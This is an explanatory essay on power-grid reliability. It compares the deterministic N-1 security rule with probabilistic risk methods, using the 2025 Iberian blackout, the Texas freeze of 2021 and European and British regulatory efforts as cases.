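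Digital Substation, a trade publication, says in its summary of the final European report that the operators' calculations showed that the grid was N-1 secure throughout that morning. The voltage limit they used partly explains this result. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal allowed 420. After the Granada trip, the voltage at the local substation was 424 kilovolts, which was within the Spanish limit but above the Portuguese one. Spanish rules required generators to stay connected for at least an hour at 440 kilovolts, so even if every plant complied, the margin above the operating limit was only 5 kilovolts.

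Red Eléctrica checks each day whether enough power stations will be running to control the voltage. It acknowledged that it always assumed they would all meet their obligations (Red Eléctrica, 2025), but many plants did not. ENTSO-E found that some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have and faced no financial consequence for it. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output instead of responding to the voltage, so they absorbed less whenever they cut production. Many protection settings also departed from the rules or from what the grid needed, and Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips breached applicable requirements. These settings were latent failures spread across many companies, and rising voltage exposed them almost simultaneously.

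Red Eléctrica says that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", and counts failures from N-1 up to N-12 in its report. The count is not very convincing. Items N-3 and N-4 are generators that did not control voltage properly, a weakness that existed before anything tripped. Most of the later items are plants that disconnected because earlier trips had raised the voltage. Any cascade looks like a high-order contingency if an analyst counts each consequence as a separate failure. One could argue that the grid was no longer N-1 secure by 12:32:57, since the loss of a single transformer was enough to start the collapse. A simulation that assumed proper voltage control and correctly set relays would have wrongly shown the grid surviving that loss.

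The simulation might also have checked the wrong part of the grid. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that the contingency analysis in control rooms checks flows and voltages on the transmission network after a loss. In Spain, the cascade spread through the relays of neighbouring power plants. Some of these relays measured the voltage inside the plants' own networks, where it could be too high while the transmission voltage was still within limits. Red Eléctrica also could not observe generators smaller than 1 MW, such as rooftop solar panels. It attributes nearly 700 MW of lost output shortly before the collapse to these small generators.

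The companies involved disagree about how much of this the operator should have foreseen. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a study for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, notes that Spain had a history of excessive voltage. The number of power stations scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025, partly because nobody had replaced a station that became unavailable the night before. Operators had also switched equipment by hand more than a hundred times that morning, which EPRI thinks may have made the grid harder to track. Both EPRI's clients and Red Eléctrica have an interest in where the blame falls. The Spanish government's inquiry gave the operator's critics some support, finding that the system lacked sufficient voltage control, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).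 The deputy prime minister said that earlier action could have prevented the collapse.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and recommends changes to each. A deterministic list of failures is poorly suited to that kind of accident, because none of its items has to look alarming on its own.

### What the rule does over decades

Individual blackouts cannot show whether the N-1 rule makes large ones rarer in the long run. It may not, because customers and power companies tend to use up whatever capacity the rule creates. A stronger line makes the grid safer at first, but then demand grows, traders send more power along the line, and the margin shrinks.

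Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008) simulated this process in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*. Their test grid represented part of an American network from an earlier period and had 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In each round, the program increased average demand by 0.005 percent and varied it randomly from place to place. It then knocked out lines at random and adjusted generation to relieve the remaining ones, cutting off customers only as a last resort. Any line that reached its limit during the adjustment might fail too. After each further failure, the program recalculated the flows, and it continued until no more lines failed.

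The researchers compared two policies for strengthening the grid. Under the N-1 policy, the program tested the ten most severe single-line losses before each round and raised the limit of any line that would have overloaded. Under the alternative, it strengthened lines only after they had failed in a cascade that cut off customers. Each simulation ran for 50,000 rounds, and the researchers used the last 30,000, when the statistics had settled.

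Every round under the N-1 policy began with a grid that could survive any one of the ten losses on the list. Customers still lost power in 11.4 percent of rounds, and the largest likely blackout cut off about a fifth of demand. If the harm from a blackout is proportional to the demand it cuts off, the larger blackouts carried more than twice the risk of the smaller ones.

In this model, the two policies produced almost the same distribution of blackout sizes, except that the N-1 policy led to fewer small blackouts. It needed about four times as much line capacity per megawatt delivered, and its average line loading was about 41 percent lower, but the extra capacity made little difference to large blackouts. Extending the list of contingencies from one to ten removed many small blackouts, but extending it from ten to fifty hardly changed the distribution.

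The 11.4 percent figure depends on how often the researchers made lines fail, so it is not a forecast for any real grid. They also left out voltage collapse, faulty relays and human error, at least one of which contributed to each of the blackouts of 2003, 2019 and 2025. Upgrades in the model could raise the limit of an existing line but not add a new one. Ren and colleagues expect more detailed models to show the same broad pattern, but acknowledge that this needs testing. Their study gives stronger evidence that a grid's growth can offset the benefit of a safety rule than it does about how much of that benefit remains.

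### Likely and unlikely losses

Kirschen and Jayaweera have shown that grids can meet the same N-1 standard while carrying quite different levels of risk, because the rule gives every loss within a category the same weight.

The usual reason for ignoring most double losses is that they are much rarer than single ones on average, but this is not true in bad weather. Suppose two lines each fail once a year, at random times. They will both fail in the same hour about once in 8,760 years. Now suppose all their failures occur during 50 stormy hours a year. Each line then has a 1 in 50 chance of failing in any stormy hour, and the chance that both fail is 1 in 2,500. With 50 such hours a year, both will fail in the same hour about once in 50 years. Each line's average failure rate is unchanged, but double failures are 175 times more frequent.

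By comparison, a transformer that fails once in 50 years fails about once in 438,000 hours. During the storm, the loss of both lines is about 175 times more likely than the loss of the transformer. An operator who follows a plain N-1 rule must limit flows to prepare for the loss of the transformer but may ignore the loss of both lines. European rules reduce the problem by having operators add exceptional events to the list when the weather makes them significantly more likely. Someone then has to judge whether the increase is large enough to add an event, so the deterministic test again depends on probability.

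### The case for the rule

Defenders of the N-1 rule can point to the many failures that had no serious consequences. Lightning struck the British grid many times on August 9, 2019, but only one strike had serious consequences. Lines trip in storms everywhere, and customers seldom notice because the remaining lines have room for the load. Even in the simulation by Ren and colleagues, the rule kept common faults from becoming small blackouts, which is mainly what its supporters want from it.

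Defenders of the N-1 rule can also argue that some famous blackouts happened because operators did not follow it. On November 4, 2006, a German operator switched off a line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Investigators found that the grid then no longer met the rule, and that the operator had relied on judgment instead of running the N-1 calculation. The disturbance left more than 15 million households across Europe without power. In September 2011, the National Academies recount, a problem at one Arizona substation grew within minutes into a blackout across Southern California. The federal inquiry found that operators had not been running the grid in an N-1 secure state. Even in 2003, the grid had been insecure for an hour before the main collapse.

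This argument defends the rule well, but it is a weaker defence of the test as operators apply it. In Ohio, the people who had to restore security could not see that they had lost it because their information system had failed, and the rule offers little protection without accurate information. The argument also does not cover Britain in 2019 or Spain in 2025, where operators had done their calculations and the grid had passed the test.

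The share of blackouts that began in secure states doesn't show how well the N-1 rule works. Suppose a grid is N-1 secure 99 percent of the time, and a blackout is 50 times more likely in any hour when it is not. About two-thirds of blackouts would still begin in secure hours, because there are many more of them. The rule could therefore be preventing a great deal of harm even if most blackouts begin in secure hours. Analysts have to estimate how much risk remains in those hours.

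## How a probabilistic risk target works on a grid

To find out how much risk remains on a grid that passes the N-1 test, an analyst has to estimate how often each combination of failures will occur and how much electricity customers will lose when it does. Power companies have made this calculation for generators since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers have proposed it for the network since the 1970s, but network operators still rely mainly on the N-1 rule.

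### Enough power stations

Loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of days or hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. To calculate it in days, let C be the generating capacity in working order on a given day and L the highest demand that day. The planner estimates the probability that C is less than L for each day and adds up the results:

LOLE = P(C₁ < L₁) + P(C₂ < L₂) + … + P(C₃₆₅ < L₃₆₅)

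Suppose a city's demand peaks at 300 MW every day. Its generators produce 100 MW each, and each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Four generators pass the N-1 test, since any three can meet the peak. But two or more of the four will be out on about 1.4 percent of days, so the city will run short about five days a year.

| Generators | Can the city lose any one? | Loss-of-load expectation (days a year) |
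| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Yes | 5.1 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.42 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.03 |

Generators break down often and need a lot of maintenance, so several are usually out at once on a large grid. High-voltage lines are out for a much smaller share of the time. Planners therefore had good reason to use probabilities for generators long before they considered using them for lines.

The usual North American target is 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. The city would need six generators to meet it. American engineers worked out the probability method in the 1930s and 1940s, and the target became customary in the following decades. Its exact origin is unclear, and nobody seems to have derived it by comparing the cost of more power stations with the harm from shortages.

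Planners disagree about what "one day in ten years" means. Some allow one day in ten years on which any shortage occurs. Others allow 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. If a typical shortage lasts four hours, the second reading allows six shortages in a decade instead of one.

Loss-of-load expectation also ignores the size of a shortage. Expected unserved energy (EUE), the energy per year that customers are expected to want and not receive, includes it. Let S be the shortfall in a given hour in megawatts, or zero if supply is sufficient, and let E[S] be its average over everything that might happen in that hour:

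EUE = E[S₁] + E[S₂] + … + E[S₈₇₆₀]

A grid that falls 10 MW short for three hours once a decade has an expected unserved energy of 3 MWh a year. If the shortfall were 5,000 MW instead, the expected unserved energy would be 1,500 MWh a year, but the loss-of-load expectation would be the same.

European planners mostly measure risk in expected hours of shortage per year, and EU rules tie each country's target to the cost of new capacity and the value customers place on supply. Estimates can vary widely from year to year. ACER's *Corrigendum of 1 July 2026 to Annex II to Decision No 06/2026* (2026), a correction by the EU agency for energy regulators, puts Estonia's figure at about 24 hours in 2028, 13 in 2030, 44 in 2033 and 15 in 2035. Malta's is below 0.1 hours from 2030 on. The agency corrected the Estonian figure for 2033 from 43.01 hours to 43.68 because someone had mislabelled two model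 runs. That change is tiny compared with the variation between years, which probably depends on assumptions about demand and which power stations will still be open.

### Following each failure to its end

A risk calculation for the network starts with a set of operating states. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) generates these states from weather data, a model of the electricity market, and the precautions operators would take. This gives thousands of plausible hours, whereas a planner running the N-1 test may study only a few, such as the summer peak.

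The analyst then needs a probability for each contingency. If a line fails λ times a year on average, its chance of failing within a period of t years is:

Q = 1 − e^(−λt)

A line that fails once a year has about a 0.011 percent chance of failing in the next hour. That average is too high for a calm day and much too low for a storm, so Statnett, the Norwegian grid operator, accounts for the weather. It starts from the average failure rate of all overhead lines at the same voltage and adjusts that rate for each line's own record. It then uses past weather at each tower to estimate how the chance of failure rises with, for example, wind speed. Finally, it applies the weather forecast to get a probability for each line and hour.

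Estimating the consequences takes more work in a risk calculation than in a deterministic test. As Sabot and colleagues point out, a pass-or-fail simulation can stop as soon as a customer loses power or the voltage stays too low for too long. A risk calculation has to continue until the grid settles or the cascade ends, because the size of the blackout matters. The analyst then estimates how long customers will wait for power to return, to convert lost megawatts into megawatt-hours.

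The calculation can also include protection failures, which a plain N-1 test leaves out. Pottonen (2005), in *A method for the probabilistic security analysis of transmission grids*, used event trees for this on Finland's 400-kilovolt grid. An event tree starts with a short circuit and branches wherever a relay or breaker could work or fail. Suppose a line has two short circuits a year, its main relay misses 1 in 100, and the backup acts too late in 1 in 20 of those cases. The branch where both fail then occurs 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years.

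Pottonen simulated the endings of these trees and sorted the results into four classes, from secure to system breakdown. She then calculated how much each component contributed to the frequency of breakdowns. The resulting ranking, which a pass-or-fail test does not produce, showed where better maintenance would help most.

The last steps are to multiply each probability by its consequence, add up the products, and compare the total with a limit. *Impact of Wind Generation on Risk-based Security Assessment of Power System* (Shahzad, 2025) studies a test grid with only 34 lines, which has 34 possible single outages, 561 double and 5,984 triple. It assumes a probability of 1 in 100 for each single outage, 1 in 10,000 for each double and 1 in a million for each triple. All the double outages together are then about a sixth as likely as all the single ones, and the triple outages add very little.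 But the assumed probabilities fall by a factor of 100 with each additional line, as they would if lines failed independently, so they leave out storms and shared towers, which can cause several lines to fail together.

### The risk on three lines

The three lines in the earlier example can carry 500 MW each. Suppose each is out 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, independently of the others. When the remaining lines cannot carry the full load, the operator cuts off just enough customers to keep those lines within their limits. There is no cascade, and no local power station makes up the shortfall.

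| Lines out | Hours a year | Cut off at 1,000 MW | Unserved energy (MWh a year) | Cut off at 1,200 MW | Unserved energy (MWh a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.2 | 0 | 0 | 200 MW | 5,245 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 500 MW | 13 | 700 MW | 18 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 1,000 MW | 0.01 | 1,200 MW | 0.01 |
| Total | | | about 13 | | about 5,260 |

With 1,000 MW on the lines, customers lose power only when at least two lines are out. There are three possible pairs, so the main term in the expected unserved energy is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 × 8,760 hours × 500 MW, or about 13 MWh a year. Raising the flow by a fifth, to 1,200 MW, multiplies the expected unserved energy by 400, because a single outage is then enough to cut off customers.

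The N-1 rule works fairly well here. Each extra megawatt adds only 0.026 MWh of expected unserved energy a year between 500 and 1,000 MW, but 26 MWh above 1,000 MW. The risk starts to climb steeply exactly at the N-1 limit, which an engineer can find without knowing any failure rates.

Now suppose the regulator allows at most 50 MWh a year. A flow of 1,000 MW passes easily. But if two of the lines share a tower, and its failure keeps both out of service 0.001 percent of the time, the grid spends about five more minutes a year with 500 MW cut off. This adds 44 MWh, raising the total to about 57, so the same flow fails. The N-1 result changes only if the planner lists the tower's failure as a separate event. At 1,200 MW, the shared tower would add only about 1 percent to the total, since ordinary single outages already cause nearly all of the risk.

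The calculation can also give partial credit for corrective action, which a deterministic test has to treat as either reliable or absent. Suppose local power stations can supply the extra 200 MW immediately after a line fails, but fail to respond in 1 outage in 100. At 1,200 MW, with no shared tower, the expected unserved energy falls from about 5,260 MWh to about 66 MWh. That is still five times the figure for 1,000 MW, and most of it comes from outages in which the local stations do not respond.

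### Equal under one test, unequal under the other

If each of the three lines were out 1 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, the N-1 limit would still be 1,000 MW, but the expected unserved energy at that limit would be about 1,310 MWh a year, 100 times as much.

Kirschen and Jayaweera (2007) looked for the same effect on the IEEE Reliability Test System, a standard model grid for comparing methods. They calculated the expected cost of outages to customers at different operating points on the security boundary, where the grid only just passes the deterministic test, and found very different levels of risk. The risk at a single point also changed considerably between fair, average and bad weather.

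The study showed how an operator could keep a deterministic limit but move it as conditions change, by comparing the savings from a looser limit with the extra risk. Control room staff would still apply a pass-or-fail rule, but someone would have to use probabilities to set it. Because the study used a test grid, it cannot show how large the differences in risk would be on a real one.

### GARPUR and the trial in Iceland

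The EU-funded research project GARPUR tried to turn this criticism into a method that grid operators could use. Under this method, the operator must keep the grid in an acceptable state with at least a chosen probability, minimise the total cost to itself and society, and study enough contingencies that the ones it leaves out carry little risk.

Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2013), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, give a mathematical form of the first two parts. Let S be the severity of the harm to customers, s_max the greatest severity that is acceptable, and ε a small probability. The acceptability constraint is:

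P(S ≤ s_max) ≥ 1 − ε

Among the plans that satisfy the risk constraint, the operator chooses the one with the lowest total cost of preventive action, expected corrective action, and expected harm to customers. The constraint prevents the operator from accepting too high a chance of a very large blackout just because the average cost is low.

For the three lines, suppose that cutting off more than 400 MW is unacceptable and that the allowed probability of this, ε, is 1 in 100,000. If the lines fail independently, a flow of 1,000 MW satisfies the constraint, because the probability that two or more lines are out is only about 3 in a million. With the shared tower, that probability rises to about 13 in a million, and the flow no longer satisfies the constraint. If failures are independent, 1,200 MW also satisfies it, since losing one line cuts off only 200 MW. The choice between the two flows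 then depends on cost. Holding the flow at 1,000 MW takes about 330 MWh of local generation for every megawatt-hour of lost supply prevented.

*Real-Time Weather-Dependent Probabilistic Reliability Assessment of the Icelandic Power System* (Perkin, 2018) restates the N-1 rule in GARPUR's terms. The grid must stay within its limits with 100 percent probability for every event on the list, all outages count equally, and nobody calculates the risk from events that are not on the list. Under GARPUR's method, the operator instead sets a limit on the risk from events left off the list, and the list grows or shrinks to meet it. Since nobody has simulated those events, the method assumes that each would black out the whole grid.

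Perkin tested the method in 2017 with live data from Landsnet, which runs Iceland's transmission grid. The program read the state of the grid and the current weather, updated each line's chance of failure, simulated the contingencies and estimated the cost of the resulting outages. On one desktop server, it worked through 1,000 contingencies in about a minute, five or six times as many as an N-1 study of the same grid would need. Over three days in June, the list of contingencies varied in length between about 100 and 500 as the weather and the equipment in service changed.

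In one case, simulating only the single losses on the N-1 list put the risk between 16,300 and 150,000 Icelandic krónur an hour. The lower figure was the expected cost of the simulated events, and the upper one added the pessimistic allowance for everything else. Simulating a list of more than 7,000 contingencies narrowed the range to 16,700 to 21,700 krónur, so the single losses accounted for at least three-quarters of the risk in the model.

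This result is somewhat reassuring about the N-1 list, at least in that case. But the program used fixed rules for how the protection system responds and did not simulate the first seconds after a fault in detail, so it could easily have missed unexpected trips like those that led to the 2019 British blackout.

Perkin also used a year of hourly data to run a version with constant failure rates. It overestimated the risk in a typical hour and showed fewer very dangerous hours. An operator who relied on it might spend too much on calm days and too little during storms.

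The control room staff complained mainly that when the risk figure rose, they could not tell whether the weather had worsened, demand had shifted or a line had gone out of service. Perkin added a written log of each simulated failure and a chart that plotted the probability of each contingency against its cost. The trial showed that operators of a small grid can run the calculation fast enough, but the program only assessed risk and did not choose what operators should do.

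### Europe's 2027 deadline

ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) made probabilistic assessment a legal duty for EU grid operators. Article 44 gives them until December 31, 2027 to develop a common method and propose it to regulators. This deadline applies only to the proposal, because regulators must approve the method before operators have to use it.

ENTSO-E, the operators' association, set up a working group that spent its first years mostly on data. ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) includes a survey that 21 operators answered. About 43 percent of them already recorded the weather at the time of a contingency, and 38 percent calculated unserved energy when they evaluated security.

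The working group's draft method would supplement the N-1 rule. It would simulate each contingency, let automatic protection act, and then disconnect anything still outside its limits, repeating this until the grid settled or a cascade began. If the grid settled, operators would estimate the unserved energy and its cost. They might then accept a contingency that cut off some customers, if it was unlikely enough.

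If the simulation predicted a cascade, the draft would assign the event a "very high or infinitive value" instead of estimating the harm. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this option would amount to a deterministic ban on cascades from any event the operators study. Analysts would avoid the hardest part of the simulation but could no longer compare the risks of different cascades.

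Progress since then has been slow. In April 2025, the working group was starting to test its ideas on models of real grids and needed the models and people to run them, according to ENTSO-E's *85th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2025). That December, ENTSO-E (2025) reported advances in data collection, impact assessment and the testing of probability calculations. ENTSO-E's *90th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026) records plans to discuss with regulators the method's key principles and the legal changes it would need. The operators agreed on a strategy for developing the method only in June 2026, with 18 months left, according to ENTSO-E's *91st System Operations Committee Meeting* (2026).

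### Britain's annual risk report

Britain has gone further than the EU on the narrow question of how large a sudden loss of power the grid should be ready for. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has required a yearly report on this since 2020, following the 2019 blackout, according to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026). The National Energy System Operator (NESO) now writes the report, which compares the cost of preparing for various losses with the risk of not doing so. The report also confirms which risks operators will leave uncovered, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)*. Ofgem approved the first edition in May 2021.

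NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) proposed lowering the grid's minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which slows any change in frequency. After a sudden loss of 1,500 MW, about the size of the first losses in 2019, the frequency would initially fall at about 0.37 hertz per second instead of 0.31. The operator would have less time to react but would spend less on keeping these machines running. The report also reassessed a policy of taking no extra action to cover all simultaneous losses, even though a simultaneous loss had caused the 2019 blackout.

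Ofgem asked for more evidence in December 2025, and NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) defended the assumptions and the frequency model. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* announced approval of the policy in May 2026, a year after NESO submitted it. An independent review by Keith Bell of the University of Strathclyde had found the general approach sound. But according to Ofgem's summary of the review, the analysis lacked detailed validation and used a simplified model of frequency.

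The review took so long that there was no time to prepare the next edition, according to Energy Live News' *NESO misses key grid-risk reports as scrutiny of operator deepens*. Ofgem dropped the requirement for a 2026 report and set a deadline of April 1, 2027 for the next one. The delay is a drawback of the method, since the regulator has to examine the model that produced the result. But the process also made the assumptions public, so an outside expert could criticise them.

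### Why adoption has been slow

Karangelos and colleagues give four reasons why neither operators nor regulators had accepted the earlier proposals: poor data, heavy computation, disputes over how to share costs, and the difficulty of showing that society would gain from moving away from the N-1 rule.

Computation is still a serious obstacle for large grids. Sabot and colleagues describe a French grid study that tested 1,980 contingencies, only eight of them double losses, in 9,870 operating states. The nearly 20 million simulations took 23 hours on 10,000 processor cores. Taking fewer samples saves time but can miss rare disasters. If a contingency causes no harm in N randomly chosen states, the analyst can be 95 percent confident only that its chance of causing harm is below about 3/N. A thousand harmless simulations therefore cannot rule out a chance of up to 0.3 percent, which matters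 if the harm is a national blackout.

Sharing costs is as much a political problem as a technical one. Because blackouts can cross borders, a common risk target would require operators to agree on what value to place on each other's outages. The N-1 rule doesn't require this agreement.

Someone also has to choose the limit. ENTSO-E's working group hopes that the first use of its method will show how much risk operators already accept, which would help them agree on an acceptable level. This is practical, but the limit would then partly reflect the level of risk that the N-1 rule happens to produce, much as the 0.1-day target reflected an old custom.

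Operators also told the working group that the N-1 rule is easy to understand and therefore easier to trust. Perkin also cites a worry that a numerical threshold would need exceptions, and that operators in an emergency might focus on complying with it instead of saving the grid. Some European operators hesitate because their national rules are still deterministic.

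## Where risk estimates go wrong

An analyst can get a risk estimate wrong by leaving out a scenario, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero, or by treating linked failures as independent. Planners made both mistakes in their forecasts for the Texas grid before February 2021, when the grid operator ordered the largest deliberate power cuts in US history.

### What Texas planned for

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes an assessment before each winter. In November 2020, its manager of resource adequacy said that ERCOT had studied normal and extreme conditions and believed there was enough generation (S&P Global, 2020). According to figures in NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020), Texas would have about 50 percent more capacity than expected peak demand.

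ERCOT compared its expected capacity of 82,513 MW with several combinations of demand, plant outages and wind. The worst left 1,352 MW to spare, according to FERC and NERC's official inquiry, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). ERCOT based its extreme values on estimates of likelihood, using demand that one winter in ten would exceed and the 95th percentile of plant outages. It gave no probabilities for the combinations, so this was not a full risk calculation.

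| | Typical case | Extreme case | February 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak demand | 57,699 MW | 67,208 MW | about 76,800 MW without the cuts |
| Capacity out of service | 8,616 MW | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW on average for two days |
| Wind output | 7,070 MW | 1,791 MW | 3,100 MW on average, 500 MW at worst |

No case combined extreme demand, extreme outages and low wind. FERC and NERC calculate that such a case would have shown a shortfall of 3,927 MW. ERCOT eventually had to cut off 20,000 MW of demand, so the missing combination explains only part of the error.

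The rest came from inputs that were too mild. ERCOT based its demand forecasts on past winters, few of which were very cold, so the forecasts did not capture how much power electric heaters draw in a severe freeze. Its figure for typical outages came from only three winters. Even its figure for extreme outages was below the 14,702 MW that Texas had lost in a freeze in February 2011.

### How the cold spread

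Late on February 14, 2021, power plants began to fail faster than ERCOT could compensate. The grid's frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays disconnected another 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. They prevented this by cutting power to customers, and the outages lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died.

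Across Texas and neighbouring states, frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the generator outages and fuel problems caused 31 percent. The cold also caused most of the fuel problems. Gas wells froze, or their owners shut them to prevent damage, while homes needed more gas for heating. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70 percent below its January average.

The power cuts then made the gas shortage worse. Most gas facilities were not on the lists of customers that utilities protect from deliberate cuts, so some lost the electricity they needed to supply power stations. Loss of power, from both storm damage and deliberate cuts, caused about 23 percent of the fall in gas production. But the cuts did not start the crisis, since 60 percent of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems had them before the cuts began.

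### Counting plants that fail together

In the earlier example, a city with six generators, each out of service 5 percent of the time, ran short on only 0.03 days a year because the outages were independent. If each generator instead has a 30 percent chance of being out on each of the five coldest days, and slightly less than 5 percent on other days to keep its yearly average at 5 percent, the city runs short on about 0.38 days a year. That is 12 times as often and exceeds the usual target of 0.1 days. A 30 percent outage rate is plausible, since Texas was missing about 41 percent of its expected capacity for two days.

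Before 2021, NERC's winter assessments assumed that gas plants could produce their full capacity even without a guaranteed fuel supply. Since then, planners have increasingly rated plants by effective load-carrying capability, the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would help the grid as much as a given plant does. They had long used this measure for wind and solar farms, and ERCOT (2022) also calculated it for thermal plants. With this measure, a plant that tends to fail when others do gets less credit than its average outage rate would suggest.

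Texas had no reliability standard for its power supply in 2021, but the state's utility commission adopted one in 2024. The standard limits how often shortages occur, how long they last and how much demand they leave unmet.

ERCOT was slower to change its worst case. One of its officials told Utility Dive (2021) that it had "failed to communicate what the potential risks were", and ERCOT added extreme scenarios. But S&P Global (2021) noted that the highest demand in ERCOT's next winter assessment was 72,772 MW, still below the February figure. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas grid vulnerable to blackouts during severe winter weather* (2021), the assessment allowed for at most 19,000 MW of outages because ERCOT expected plants to be better prepared. They may well have been, but ERCOT was relying heavily on that preparation when it set a worst case milder than an event nine months earlier.

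### Averages built on a few bad years

One month before the crisis, Carden and Dombrowsky (2021) published *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins*, a probabilistic study of the Texas grid as they expected it to be in 2024. They ran 10,000 simulations, combining 40 years of past weather with five levels of demand forecast error and 50 random draws of plant outages. In the simulations, the average shortage cut off 1,541 MW for 2.9 hours, and the expected unserved energy was about 2,171 MWh a year.

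The power cuts in February 2021 averaged about 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 MWh. That is about 450 times the annual unserved energy in the study. The comparison is rough because the study was not a forecast for that winter. But its weather data went back to 1980 and included the 2011 freeze, which suggests that the simulated plants did not fail together in the cold as real ones do.

The average also rested on very little data about extreme years. The weather of 2011, with its exceptionally hot summer, accounted for a fifth of the average. Carden and Dombrowsky gave each of the 40 years the same weight, although some people considered 2011 a once-in-a-century year. Weighting it that way would lower the average to about 1,940 MWh, but 40 years of data are too few to determine which weight is right.

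Two policies with similar average costs can also carry very different risks. In the study, raising spare capacity from 10 to 15 percent of peak demand changed the average yearly cost by only about $5 million, because the savings from fewer shortages roughly cancelled the cost of extra power stations. A regulator who saw only that average would have almost no reason to prefer either policy. Yet the increase cut expected unserved energy from 7,485 to 466 MWh a year and made very expensive years less likely.

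Estimates of harm can be just as unreliable. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas multiplied the energy Texans went without by an estimated cost per megawatt-hour and got $4.3 billion. Broader estimates of the state's losses ranged from $80 billion to $130 billion. A fixed cost per megawatt-hour values the seventieth hour without heat the same as the first, and it leaves out the deaths.

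### Cascades and heavy tails

The probability of a cascade is especially hard to calculate because each step depends on the ones before it. A relay may be very unlikely to trip on a normal day but almost certain to trip after three other losses, and analysts have few records of grids in such a state. In Spain in 2025, they would also have needed the actual relay settings at many power plants, and some of those settings broke the rules.

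Small errors in the probability of each step multiply along a chain of failures. Suppose a blackout requires eight further trips after the first failure, each with a 50 percent chance of following the one before. The chance that all eight happen is 1 in 256. An analyst who puts each step at 25 percent gets 1 in 65,536, which is 256 times too low. Adding up many possible chains does not correct this if the analyst has made the same mistake in all of them.

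Analysts could instead estimate the risk from past blackouts, but blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues found this pattern in 15 years of North American records. The sizes roughly followed a power law, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds size s falls as a power of s:

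P(S > s) = (s_min / s)^α

Here s_min is the smallest blackout in the data, and α determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare, so large blackouts contribute as much to the total as small ones. If α is 1 or less and sizes have no upper limit, the average is infinite. A real blackout cannot cut off more than the grid's total demand, so the average is finite, but it depends heavily on large blackouts that may not have happened yet.

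For example, suppose α is 1, the smallest blackout is 100 MW and the largest possible is 100,000 MW. Half of all blackouts are below 200 MW, but the average is about 790 MW. Only 1 in 100 exceeds 10,000 MW, and these account for about 42 percent of the average. An analyst with records of 100 blackouts has a 37 percent chance of having none above 10,000 MW, and would then typically estimate the average at about 465 MW, some 40 percent too low.

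Choosing the wrong type of distribution would be a much bigger mistake. Under an exponential distribution with the same average, only about 1 blackout in 300,000 would exceed 10,000 MW.

### What testing can show

If a system has passed every test, its measured failure rate is zero, but its true rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

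(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total.

The trials must also be independent and representative of real use. If the 300,000 trials consist of 3,000 different tests, each run in 100 nearly identical versions that always give the same result, the bound is only about 1 in 1,000. Storms also differ in how severely they test a grid. According to The Cannon Online's *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1* (2026), Texas was fortunate that Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, brought mostly sleet instead of freezing rain or wet snow.

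In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to software for aircraft and other life-critical systems. Suppose such software must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

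Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs, and extrapolated the trend to the required rate. For one program, the trend reached that rate after the removal of 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy can justify a very low risk estimate only if testers show that errors are independent, which is as hard as testing the whole system. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. Now suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint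 failure, although joint failures would be hundreds of times more frequent than independence implies.

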